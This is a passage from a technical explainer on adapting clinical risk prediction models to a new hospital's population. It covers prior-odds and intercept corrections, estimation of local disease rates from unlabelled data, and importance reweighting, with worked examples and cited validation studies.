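Only one value of δ makes the average predicted risk match the local disease rate, because raising δ raises every risk. Like the prior-odds correction, intercept matching shifts all the log-odds by the same constant, but the two methods' constants can differ. The prior-odds correction calculates its constant from the two outcome rates alone, while intercept matching takes the local patients' characteristics into account.

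The difference matters in the earlier example of a single test, where the model gives 40% to patients who test positive and 5% to the rest. The source rate is 12%, and the share of positives rises from 20% to 40% at the target hospital. Suppose the hospital now also learns its outcome rate:

| What changed | Known local rate | True risks (positive, negative) | Prior-odds correction | Intercept matching |
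|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | 19% | 40%, 5% | 53%, 8% | 40%, 5% |
| Outcome rate | 49.7% | 83%, 28% | 83%, 28% | 83%, 28% |
| Assay | 12% | 22.5%, 5% | 40%, 5% | 26%, 3% |

If only the mix of patients differs, the model's original risks are still correct. The prior-odds correction nevertheless multiplies everyone's odds by 1.72 because the rate rose from 12% to 19%, even though the larger number of positive patients already explains the rise. The corrected risks then average 26%, well above the known 19%. Under prevalence shift, they would average 19%, apart from chance and any error in the original model. The mismatch is therefore a useful warning that the correction may not apply, and checking for it requires only the local scores.

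Intercept matching is right whenever every patient's log-odds have changed by the same amount, including zero, even if the mix of patients has changed. This covers covariate shift, prevalence shift and some combinations of the two. However, the average predicted risk always matches the local disease rate, even when individual risks are wrong, so checking the average can't reveal the error. With the new assay, intercept matching gives positive patients a risk of 26% instead of the correct 22.5%, and negative patients 3% instead of 5%. Hospitals with local scores would benefit from calculating both corrections and investigating if they disagree.

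More than one way of transforming a model's predictions will match a known rate. Tasche (2025) makes this point in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* for credit risk, where banks adjust models to a target default rate. A known rate supplies only one equation, which is enough to fix a constant but not a slope as well. Tasche's preferred methods rely on additional assumptions linked to the AUROC.

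Medicine already uses a version of intercept matching. The SMART2 score predicts further heart attacks and strokes in patients with cardiovascular disease. *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk* adapted the score to four European regions by dividing the mean predicted risk by the observed incidence and rescaling the underlying event rate by one constant per region. The data for the low-risk region came from 240,443 British patients. For regions without a large representative source, the paper averaged the constants from the available cohorts.

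### How cardiovascular charts are fitted to countries

The most widely used corrections of this kind are in the charts doctors use to estimate a healthy person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Few countries have followed enough people for ten years to build their own model, but most can estimate their cardiovascular death rate and average blood pressure.

The SCORE2 working group (2021), in *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, built the current European charts in stages:

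1. They estimated how much age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol each raise the risk, using 677,684 people in 45 cohorts.
2. They sorted countries into four regions by cardiovascular death rate, from under 100 to at least 300 deaths per 100,000 people a year.
3. They converted death rates into rates of all events, fatal or not, with multipliers for each age group and sex. The multipliers came from records on 10.8 million people.
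4. They collected the average risk factors for each age group and sex in each region, and adjusted the model so that its predictions at those averages agreed with the event rates.

The LIFE-CVD2 model, which extends the predictions to a lifetime, uses a similar approach. *Prediction of individual lifetime cardiovascular risk and potential treatment benefit* (LIFE-CVD2 Working Group, 2024) describes the last step more fully. The working group enters the average risk factors for each five-year age group into the model to predict one-year risk. They then regress the observed annual risks on these predictions, separately for men and women, and use the fitted relationship to convert individual predictions.

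This is closer to intercept matching than to the prior-odds correction. If a country has more events because more people smoke, the higher smoking average already raises the predictions, so the adjustment only has to account for the remaining difference. Because there is a rate for each age group rather than a single overall rate, the regression can also correct how steeply risk rises with age. But it can't show whether smoking or blood pressure matters more in one country than in another. The SCORE2 working group assumes that these relative risks carry over, citing similar relative risks and good discrimination in cohorts from all four regions.

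Fitting the model at the average risk factors also introduces a small error, because a person with average risk factors does not have the group's average risk. If the logarithm of risk within an age group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the group's average risk is about 8% higher than the risk of its average member. A chart that assigns the group's event rate to the average member will then overpredict risk by about 8%.

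The adjustment can greatly change a patient's estimated risk. A 50-year-old male smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and the same cholesterol readings has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in the low-risk region and 14.0% in the very-high-risk region. *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* (Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues, 2019) divides the world into 21 regions and gives a 60-year-old male smoker a risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia for the same readings. It adjusts heart disease and stroke separately because the balance between the two varies widely between regions.

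There is much less evidence on whether the adjusted risks are accurate than on discrimination. Kaptoge and colleagues tested discrimination in 19 cohorts with 1.1 million people, but only one, from New Zealand, was nationally representative and suitable for checking calibration. Five-year predictions agreed well with outcomes in that cohort. For the other regions, they compared predictions with the same incidence estimates they had used to adjust the model. The SCORE2 working group checked calibration against individual outcomes only in British records, although its predicted event rates also agreed with registries in five western European countries. The group had no suitable data to estimate multipliers for the very-high-risk region, so it used those of the high-risk region.

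Independent validations have had mixed results. Kist, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population*, followed 155,000 people around The Hague. The chart for low-risk countries, which include the Netherlands, predicted 5,495 events, but 6,966 occurred. The ratio of observed to predicted risk was 1.30 in men and 1.22 in women, and it reached 2.5 in Surinamese men on low incomes. The chart for moderate-risk countries fitted the whole group closely, with a ratio of 1.02. Half the patients had no recorded smoking status, and Kist and colleagues counted them as non-smokers, which lowers their predicted risk and may explain some of the shortfall.

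In *Validation of SCORE2 on a sample from the Russian population* (2024), Svinin, Kutsenko and colleagues found that the chart was accurate for men in Russia, which is part of the very-high-risk region, but typically overestimated women's risk by 2.6 percentage points. But investigators had lost track of about a third of the events, so Svinin and colleagues had to scale up the observed rates by a factor derived partly from a Moscow study that began in 1988.

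### How a local rate can mislead

Rates go out of date. *Predicting 10-Year Risk of Fatal Cardiovascular Disease in Germany* describes how researchers updated the country's risk charts by replacing death statistics from 1999 with figures from 2012. In a national sample of adults, the update lowered the average predicted risk by 29% and halved the share of people at high risk. Doctors using the old charts would have treated many people based on outdated death rates.

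The rate may also count something other than what the model predicts. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues treat an "intermediate" laboratory result as resistant, because it doesn't justify a standard dose. A hospital that enters only the share of results reported as resistant will make every prediction too low. Death rates can also differ within the same database. The 185-hospital study reports a mean hospital death rate of 5.2% in eICU, while Uddin and colleagues, who made their predictions 48 hours into a stay, found an overall rate of 11.9%. Entering 5.2% into their model would have wrongly cut every patient's predicted odds of death by more than half.

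Even a correct hospital-wide rate may not fit the patients in a particular unit. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* samples susceptible to ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% across units, so the odds of resistance were almost eleven times as high in the worst unit as in the best. National rates can be even less representative. At the team's four centres, 54.3% of *Enterococcus faecium* samples were resistant to vancomycin, compared with about 30% nationally.

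A less obvious problem with published hospital death rates is that they may not be raw rates. Medicare's Hospital Compare website reports deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, and *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) explains that statisticians adjust these rates for how ill each hospital's patients were. They also pull small hospitals' rates towards the national average, because those hospitals' own numbers are unstable. Both steps make sense for comparing hospitals, but they can remove the difference that the recalibration formula depends on.

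Using the raw rate from a small hospital makes the estimates unstable again. The standard error of logit(π) is about 1/√(nπ(1 − π)), where n is the number of patients. If 20 of 200 patients died, the 95% interval for the odds runs from the estimate divided by about 1.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.6. The correction carries any error in the rate into every patient's risk estimate, in the same direction. If nobody died, the formula fails because the logit of zero is minus infinity.

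### A rate is a summary of outcomes

Corrections based on a known rate need no labels for individual patients, but somebody had to determine the outcomes to calculate the rate. If the rate comes from the same patients whose scores the hospital holds, intercept matching gives the same intercept as re-estimating it from their labelled outcomes. This is because the fitted intercept in logistic regression makes the predicted and observed totals equal, so it depends on the outcomes only through their total.

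A hospital that calculates its own death rate should first check whether it can link those deaths to the model's predictions. If it can, it could also estimate the calibration slope and see whether the errors differ between groups of patients, as Kist and colleagues did in The Hague. The rate alone is most useful when linking is impossible, for example because a registry releases only totals or the count covers patients treated before the hospital had the model. If nobody has counted the outcomes, the hospital has to estimate the rate from its unlabelled records.

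## Estimating the local disease rate from unlabelled patients

The target hospital can run the model on its own patients and measure what fraction it flags. That fraction is not the disease rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. But if the source hospital has measured how often the model makes each kind of mistake, the target hospital can correct for these mistakes to estimate the disease rate, then use that estimate in the prior-odds correction. Methods for estimating the rate differ in how much of the model's output they use, but they all assume prevalence shift.

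### Correcting the share of patients flagged

Let π be the unknown outcome rate. The flagged patients are the true cases that the model catches plus the false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at the source hospital, so its false positive rate was 10%. If it flags 18% of patients at the target hospital, the estimated disease rate there is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 11.4%.

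Machine-learning researchers call this the confusion-matrix method, after the table of predicted against true classes. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) traces it to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck on comparing screening tests. The source hospital has to share only two numbers, and the target hospital doesn't need access to the model's inputs.

The estimate is reliable only if the sensitivity and specificity also hold at the target hospital. If the specificity there is 85% and the model still flags 18% of patients, the disease rate is (0.18 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or 4.6%. A hospital that used 11.4% instead would overestimate every patient's odds of the outcome by a factor of 2.7.

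Chance adds further error. With 1,000 target patients, the 95% interval around 11.4% runs from about 8% to 15%, even if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. Usually they are estimates too. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, name bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, and Bayesian methods as two standard ways to measure the uncertainty. Neither kind of interval accounts for a change in specificity between the hospitals.

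For several diagnoses, the single equation becomes a set of equations. Let M be a matrix in which each column shows how the model classifies source patients with one true diagnosis, v the shares of target patients given each prediction, and p the true shares. Then

v = M p, so p = M⁻¹ v

In this invented example, a model sorts chest X-rays into three classes:

| Prediction | Truly no pneumonia | Truly bacterial | Truly viral | Share of target patients |
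|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumonia | 90% | 10% | 10% | 74% |
| Bacterial | 5% | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Viral | 5% | 20% | 60% | 14% |

Solving the equations gives true shares of 80%, 5% and 15%. The raw predictions made bacterial pneumonia look almost as common as viral pneumonia, when it is a third as common. The equations have a unique solution only if the matrix can be inverted. If the model classified bacterial and viral cases identically, their columns would be the same and any split between them would fit the data. If the columns are nearly the same, small chance differences in v produce large changes in p. *A comparative evaluation of quantification methods* found that estimates were generally worse with several classes than with two.

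### The expectation-maximisation method

The confusion-matrix method only counts flags, so it treats a patient with a predicted risk of 51% like one with 99%. Averaging the predicted risks uses these differences but gives a biased estimate of the disease rate. Ziegler and Czyż prove that, under prevalence shift, a calibrated model's average prediction for a yes-or-no outcome moves in the right direction but not far enough. It falls short because the predictions still have the source hospital's disease rate built into them. In the single-test example, the average prediction rises from 12% at the source to 19% at the target, but the true rate under prevalence shift is 49.7%.

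Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker popularised a solution in 2002, although Peters and Coberly had published the same procedure in 1976. It takes the average as a first guess and then improves it:

1. Start with the source rate as the current estimate.
2. Apply the prior-odds correction to each target patient's original risk, using the current estimate as the local rate.
3. Average the corrected risks and make that average the new estimate.
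4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the first round changes no risks, because the current estimate is still the source rate of 12%, and the average is 19%. In the second round, correcting from 12% to 19% raises the risks from 40% and 5% to 53.4% and 8.3%. Since 40% of patients test positive, the new estimate is

0.4 × 53.4% + 0.6 × 8.3% = 26.3%

The estimate is 32.7% after the third round and 48.3% after the tenth, and it settles at 49.7%. The confusion-matrix method gives the same answer, as it must when the model has only two possible outputs. When the model has more than two possible scores, the two methods can differ.

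Step 2 is an expectation step and step 3 is a maximisation step, which gives the method its name. The final estimate is the rate that makes the target patients' scores most probable. It also equals the average of the corrected risks. When the local rate is already known, a difference between it and the average corrected risk suggests that prevalence shift may not hold. That check is unavailable here because the procedure continues until the estimated rate and the average agree, whatever has changed between the hospitals.

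The method also needs a model that was calibrated at the source, because it in effect calculates sensitivity and specificity from the predicted risks instead of using measured values. Suppose an overconfident model gives positives a risk of 52% and negatives 2%, when their true source risks are 40% and 5%. Its average prediction at the source is the correct 12%, but its predictions imply a sensitivity of 86.7% and a false positive rate of 10.9%, when the true figures are 66.7% and 13.6%. The estimated disease rate then converges to 38.4% instead of 49.7%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 49.7%, because it uses error rates measured on labelled source patients.

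### When the estimates converge

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, showed that under prevalence shift, expectation-maximisation finds the true rate as the number of target patients grows if the model is calibrated on source patients and its confusion matrix, built from the predicted probabilities, can be inverted. For a yes-or-no outcome, a calibrated model meets the second condition if it discriminates at all. With several diagnoses, the predicted probabilities must be calibrated jointly. Among source patients to whom the model gives 60%, 30% and 10% for three diagnoses, those must be the actual proportions, which checking each diagnosis separately does not establish.

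With a limited number of patients, Garg and colleagues bound the error in the estimated ratios of target to source rates. In simplified form,

error ≤ (A/√m + C × source calibration error) / σ

where m is the number of target patients, A and C are constants, and σ measures how well the predictions separate the classes. Four times as many target patients halve the first term but do nothing to the second. A hospital with a million unlabelled records and a poorly calibrated model will get a precise but wrong estimate. A small σ, which indicates a weak model, magnifies both terms.

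Garg and colleagues also show that the two methods are closely related. Both find the outcome rate at which the source data, reweighted to that rate, would produce the predictions seen at the target. The confusion-matrix method first reduces each prediction to a class, which is a very coarse form of calibration because everyone in a predicted class gets the same risk. When Garg and colleagues ran expectation-maximisation on these coarse risks, it did about as well as the confusion-matrix method. On finely calibrated risks, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower. So the advantage comes from the detail in the scores rather than from the iterations. These tests used simulated data and two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

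*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer method that is meant to depend less on calibration. The method first counts the predicted classes of the target records that the model classifies most confidently. It then goes through the remaining records from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the class shares counted so far, and adds the most probable class to the count. A last pass applies the resulting rates to every record and counts the classes again. The exact probabilities matter less because only the most probable class has to be right.

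Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The figures below are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for CIFAR-10 under the most extreme shifts in their main comparison, with 2,500 labelled source images for calibration:

| Calibration at the source | Confusion matrix | Expectation-maximisation | Incremental updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Spread of the scores only | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
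| Spread, plus a constant for each class | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |

Without calibration, the old confusion-matrix method was clearly the best. The choice of calibration method mattered more than the choice between the two newer estimators.

Incremental updating is a doubtful choice for most clinical risk models. Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier that is highly confident about most records, but many clinical models rarely predict a risk above 50%. In the single-test example, "no outcome" is initially the most probable class for every patient, so the count of outcomes starts at zero. Every correction leaves it at zero, and the final estimate is 0% instead of 49.7%.

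Zhang and colleagues also found that a good estimate doesn't guarantee better decisions. Under extreme shifts, correcting the predictions raised accuracy but lowered the share of cases the classifier recognised, averaged across classes. Lower rates for rare classes make the classifier predict them less often. In medicine this can mean more missed cases, unless the alert threshold reflects how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

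### A separate rate for each group of patients

A single disease rate for a whole hospital hides differences between its departments. Ziegler and Czyż propose estimating a separate rate for each group of patients, including groups the model's developers never considered. They call this procedure unsupervised recalibration.

The developers divide the source predictions into a few ranges, such as quarters, and record the share of patients with the outcome, and of patients without it, that falls in each range. In each target group, the hospital counts the patients in each range and finds the outcome rate that best fits the counts. A penalty pulls this estimate towards the source rate, so the estimate for a group of 20 patients stays close to the source rate, while the estimate for a group of 2,000 can move further from it. The hospital then applies the prior-odds correction within each group.

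Suppose the model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 38% of patients in the emergency department and 12% in a screening clinic. Ignoring the penalty, the estimated disease rates are 40% and 2.9%. If the source rate was 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a corrected risk of 60% in the emergency department and 6.2% in the clinic. Correcting each department separately can change how patients rank across the hospital, which a single hospital-wide correction can't do. This may improve discrimination, because it uses information the model did not have, namely the patient's department.

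Ziegler and Czyż tested the method on 57,742 pictures of beetles and butterflies. Beetles made up 11% of the pictures, but the classifier, calibrated on equal numbers of each, predicted an average beetle probability of 23% to 27%, depending on how much the pictures had been shrunk. The method estimated the beetle share at 17% or less, and accuracy rose from 83% to 89% on the smallest pictures and from 88% to 93% on the largest. The error rates used in the correction came from only 200 full-size pictures, while the test pictures were all smaller. This mismatch resembles a change of scanner and may account for some of the remaining error.

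Correcting each group separately can do harm if the model already accounts for the group. A model that uses the patient's ward as a predictor already predicts higher risks in high-risk wards, and a correction by ward may raise them again. Ziegler and Czyż also advise against the method where groups should be treated alike. Their example is adjusting university admission tests by parental income, which would favour the richer of two applicants with similar scores.

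In a simulation where 5% of the training records and 50% of the test records had the outcome, the confusion-matrix method did not reliably recover the rate, even with 3,000 test records. Expectation-maximisation and unsupervised recalibration did. The confusion-matrix method probably struggled because a classifier trained on such a rare outcome gives hardly anyone a risk above 50%. If the cut-off for counting patients is 50%, sensitivity and the false positive rate are then both near zero, and the formula divides by the small difference between them. A hospital can avoid this by using a lower cut-off, provided the source hospital has measured the error rates at that cut-off.

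### How many patients each stage needs

All these methods correct the outcome rate but leave other errors in the model's risks as they were. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, analyse a two-stage procedure that first repairs the model at the source and then moves it to the target. They measure the average squared gap between the recalibrated risk and the true outcome rate among patients with the same original score. This error splits exactly into two parts:

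total error = calibration error + loss of sharpness

The calibration error is the gap between each recalibrated risk and the outcome rate among patients who receive it. Recalibration loses sharpness when it assigns the same risk to patients whose scores reflected different risks.

In the first stage, the developers sort labelled source patients by score, divide them into B equal groups, and replace each score with its group's observed outcome rate. Using more groups better separates patients with different risks, but leaves fewer patients for estimating each group's rate. With n source patients, the calibration error grows roughly as B/n and the loss of sharpness shrinks as 1/B². The best B is proportional to the cube root of n, and the total error then falls as n^(−2/3), so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as many labelled patients.

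The second stage applies the prior-odds correction. Only one number is unknown, so the error falls as 1/n and a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many target patients. Sun and colleagues simulated a move from a source with a 50% outcome rate to a target with 10%, using 1,000 labelled source patients and 100 labelled target patients:

| Procedure | Calibration error | Loss of sharpness | Total | Typical error in a patient's risk |
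|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source stage only | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 | 14 points |
| Rate correction only | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 | 16 points |
| Recalibrating from scratch at the target | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 23 points |
| Both stages | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 | 6 points |

The last column is the square root of the total. Correcting the disease rate without first fixing the model's calibration gave worse results than leaving the rate uncorrected, which is another reason to calibrate the model at the source hospital.

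The theoretical guarantee requires far more patients than the simulation used. At 95% confidence, it requires at least 1,560 target patients if 10% of them have the outcome, and 15,600 if 1% do. It also requires at least 3,600 source patients if 50% of them have the outcome and there are ten groups.

Sun and colleagues took the target rate from labelled patients, but they show that the error of label-free estimates also falls as 1/n. That error can still be much larger than the error from the same number of labelled patients. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an outcome rate of 11.4%, the confusion-matrix method needs about three unlabelled patients to match the precision of one labelled patient. If the sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, it needs about 60.

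### Thirty medical imaging tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest medical test of these ideas in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained neural networks on 30 public classification tasks, with images including X-rays, brain scans, endoscopy images and retinal photographs. They then tested each network on images in which the most common class was one to ten times as frequent as the rarest. At a ratio of ten, about 9% of the images in a two-class task belong to the rarer class.

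Calibration error generally grew as the class frequencies moved away from those in the development data. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, did not prevent this. The error stayed close to zero when Godau and colleagues also added a constant for each class and weighted the labelled calibration images to match the new frequencies.

Thresholds tuned on the development images did not suit the new class frequencies. Choosing the most probable class after recalibration reduced the penalty from wrong decisions by 25% on average, compared with doing so from uncorrected scores. Performance in development was also an unreliable guide to performance in deployment, with or without recalibration. Without it, accuracy changed by up to 0.18 between the two, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are right, changed by up to 0.46.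 With recalibration, accuracy changed by up to 0.41, because it depends directly on how common each class is. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Estimate the local rates from medical records, epidemiological research or the unlabelled images, after confirming that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the reverse.
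2. Recalibrate on labelled source images, weighting each class by its local rate divided by its source rate.
3. Measure performance by expected cost: the local rate of each class times the frequency and cost of each kind of mistake, added together.
4. Derive the threshold from those costs. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.
5. Validate the result on data from the new hospital.

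The last step requires labels, and Godau and colleagues call it indispensable.

In 2023, the researchers gave the networks the true rates or slightly altered versions of them. An extended study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also estimated the rates from the images and concluded that such estimates can be accurate and reliable. Its released code includes networks retrained with rates from the confusion-matrix method. The study's results are encouraging evidence that the estimators can work with real medical images and imperfect classifiers. But the researchers created the shifts by resampling each dataset, so patients with a given disease looked the same in the images before and after. The tests therefore do not show how accurate the estimates would be with images from another hospital's scanners and patients.

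### How the estimated rate goes wrong

When an outcome is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly distort the estimated rate. Suppose 1% of target patients have the outcome and the model again has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 10.7% of patients, and more than nine in ten of those flags are false positives. If the specificity at the target is actually 89% but the estimate still assumes 90%, the estimated rate is 2.4%, more than double the true rate. If it is actually 91%, the estimate is −0.4%, which is impossible. Yet a specificity of 90% measured on 500 source patients without the outcome has a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. Even with the error rates known exactly, estimating the 1% rate to within half a percentage point would require about 30,000 target patients.

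The estimate can entirely omit a new subtype of the disease. Suppose 10% of target patients have the familiar form and another 10% have a new form that the model flags no more often than it flags healthy people. The model flags 17% of patients, and the formula returns exactly 10%. Correcting to 10% instead of the true rate of 20% lowers every patient's predicted risk, including that of patients with the new form, whose scores were already too low.

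Changes in patients without the disease can distort the estimate just as much. Chronic kidney disease, for example, can raise troponin in people who are not having a heart attack. If the target hospital has a large dialysis unit, a heart attack model may flag more of its patients, and the extra flags will inflate the estimated heart attack rate. The correction then raises the predicted risk for every patient in the hospital, including those without kidney disease.

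The estimators can agree and still be wrong, because they share the assumption that has failed. In the single-test example, the confusion-matrix method and expectation-maximisation both return 49.7%, whether the true rate is 19% (only the mix of patients has changed) or 12% (the hospital has a new assay).

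## Reweighting the original data to match the new hospital's patients

Reweighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, counts some source patients more heavily than others so that the source data resemble the target hospital's patients, then recalibrates or refits the model on the weighted data. It helps only if the model is wrong about some kinds of patient, because a model that is right about every kind needs no recalibration under covariate shift, as the single-test example showed.

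### Errors that cancel at one hospital but not another

Suppose a model ignores frailty and predicts a 20% risk for a group of source patients, half of them frail. The frail patients' true risk is 30% and the others' is 10%, so the average is 20% and the model looks well calibrated. At the target hospital, 80% of the patients given this prediction are frail. The average risk across frail and non-frail patients there is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, so the model underestimates it, even though each group has the same risk as at the source hospital.

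Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, compared a correct and an incorrect model in a simulation. The outcome depended on the square of a single feature, and target patients tended to have high values of that feature. The correct model, which included the square, had a mean squared error in the target population of 45.8 when fitted to unweighted source data and 46.2 when fitted to weighted data. Weighting made this model slightly worse because it added noise.

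Weighting reduced a straight-line model's error from 66.3 to 58.0. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 44.6 because the outcome varies randomly, so weighting removed nearly two-fifths of the avoidable error. But the straight-line model's error at the source rose from 34.5 to 43.6. The line now fitted the high values better and the low ones worse.

### Getting the weights from a classifier

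The importance weight of a patient with features x is

w(x) = share of target patients with features x / share of source patients with features x

In the single-test example, 20% of patients test positive at the source hospital and 40% at the new one, so each source patient who tested positive gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2. Each source patient who tested negative gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

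With dozens of features, almost every patient has a unique combination, and nobody can count the shares directly. A classifier that tells the two hospitals apart gets round this. The developers pool unlabelled records from both hospitals and train the classifier to predict which hospital each record came from. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a record came from the target = w(x) × (number of target records / number of source records)

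With 1,000 records from each hospital, the pool contains 400 target positives and 200 source positives. The weight for a positive record is the odds that it came from the target, which are 400/200 = 2. If the two samples differ in size, every weight changes by the same factor, which doesn't change the fitted model.

The classifier has to be well calibrated. If it gives a record a 90% chance of coming from the target when the true chance is 67%, the weight is 9 instead of 2. It also has to account for interactions between features. *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial*, which applies such weights to the benefits of screening, uses a classifier with nonlinear effects for age, body mass index and smoking history, and interactions such as age with smoking status. Developers should leave out features that identify the hospital but have no bearing on the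 outcome, such as a local format for test codes, because they can let the classifier tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, which makes the weights useless.

### Weighted recalibration step by step

With the weights in hand, the source hospital can repeat ordinary logistic recalibration on its own labelled patients:

1. Train the hospital classifier and convert its odds into a weight wᵢ for each source patient.
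2. Run the clinical model on labelled source patients who were not in its training data, to get their predicted risks pᵢ.
3. For any trial values of a and b, calculate the recalibrated risks qᵢ = logit⁻¹(a + b · logit(pᵢ)).
4. Choose the a and b that minimise −Σ wᵢ [yᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)], where yᵢ is 1 for patients with the outcome and 0 for the rest.
5. Apply the same a and b to the target hospital's patients.

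The expression in step 4 is the usual penalty for logistic regression, except that a patient with a weight of 2 counts as two patients. At its minimum, the weighted total of the recalibrated risks equals the weighted number of outcomes.

In the frailty example, the source data contain 150 outcomes among 500 frail patients and 50 among the 500 others. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for frail patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the others, so the weighted number of outcomes is 240 + 20 = 260 per 1,000 patients. Because everyone has the same prediction, only the intercept can be estimated. It is 0.34, which raises the predicted risk from 20% to 26%. In the single-test example, where the model is already correct, the procedure would return a = 0 and b = 1, apart from chance variation.

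The new figure of 26% is right on average, but it is still too low for frail patients and further than the old figure from the other patients' true risk of 10%. A model would need to include frailty to separate the two groups. Steingrimsson and colleagues re-estimate every coefficient in the model on the weighted source data, instead of only a and b. They also recommend weighting the errors used to choose between candidate models, because the model that predicts best for source patients may not predict best for target patients.

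Whichever version the developers choose, both hospitals must have recorded frailty, because covariate shift does not hold without it. Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that the features needed for covariate shift to hold may far outnumber those worth including in the model. The source outcomes must also be representative. If clinicians tested only some patients, the weights must also correct for that selection.

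### How many patients the weights leave

Unequal weights make an estimate depend on fewer patients. The effective sample size expresses this loss:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an average of the same precision, provided the outcome varies about as much in every group. For 1,000 source patients in the single-test example, the weights add up to 200 × 2 + 800 × 0.75 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 200 × 4 + 800 × 0.5625 = 1,250. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/1,250 = 800.

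Reweighting reduces the effective sample size much more when the target hospital has many patients of a kind that is rare at the source. Suppose dialysis patients make up 1% of source patients and 30% of target patients. In a source sample of 1,000, the ten dialysis patients each get a weight of 30, and the others get about 0.71. The effective sample size falls to about 105, and one more death among those ten patients would raise the weighted death rate by 3 percentage points.

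Many small differences between the hospitals' patients can reduce the effective sample size as much as one large difference. If ten unrelated features each rise from 20% of patients to 40%, an original sample of 1,000 has an effective size of 1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 107. This is a reason to weight only on features that matter to the outcome.

### Capping the weights

Analysts often cap, or clip, the largest weights so that a few patients do not dominate the results. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, which extends results from addiction trials to wider populations, trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* trims its weights at the 99th percentile.

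A cap reduces the effect of chance but leaves the weighted patients less like the target's. Suppose that in the dialysis example the true risk is 50% for dialysis patients and 10% for everyone else, so the target's outcome rate is 22%:

| Weights | Effective sample size | Estimated outcome rate, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10.4% | 1.0 points |
| Capped at 10 | 428 | 15.0% | 2.1 points |
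| Uncapped | 105 | 22.0% | 4.8 points |

Here the cap isn't worth using, because it introduces an error of 7 points to reduce the standard error by 2.7 points. A percentile cap can be even worse. If dialysis patients made up 0.9% of the source data instead of 1%, a cap at the 99th percentile would give them the same weight as everyone else and undo the correction completely.

### Patients missing from the source data

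Reweighting also requires overlap, because it cannot add patients who are absent from the source data. If the source data cover only adults and 30% of the new hospital's patients are children, the weighted data will still contain only adults. Any risk the model predicts for a child is extrapolated from adults.

The average weight reveals this problem, because it should be close to 1 but falls to 0.7 when 30% of target patients have no counterpart in the source data. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 hides this drop. The effective sample size does not reveal the problem. If the adults at the two hospitals are alike, every source patient gets the same weight of 0.7, so the effective sample size for 1,000 patients is still 1,000.

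A more direct check is to look for target patients to whom the classifier assigns almost no probability of being source patients. *Transporting*, a tutorial on applying study results to new populations, plots the classifier's probabilities for both groups before and after weighting. The source data cannot represent target patients whose probabilities fall in a range with no source patients. The hospital can then withhold the model from those patients and reweight for the rest.

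### From a lung cancer trial to the US population

The team's applied example is a model that predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, including Steingrimsson, 2022) describes it in detail. The source data came from 25,825 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial who had CT scans. The target population was all US adults who met the trial's entry criteria. They had to be aged 55 to 74, have a long history of heavy smoking, and either still smoke or have stopped within the past 15 years.

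Information about the target came from 189 eligible people in NHANES, a national health survey. The survey does not follow people over time, so it has no lung cancer outcomes. It also deliberately oversamples some groups, so Morrison and colleagues used the survey's sampling weights when training the classifier.

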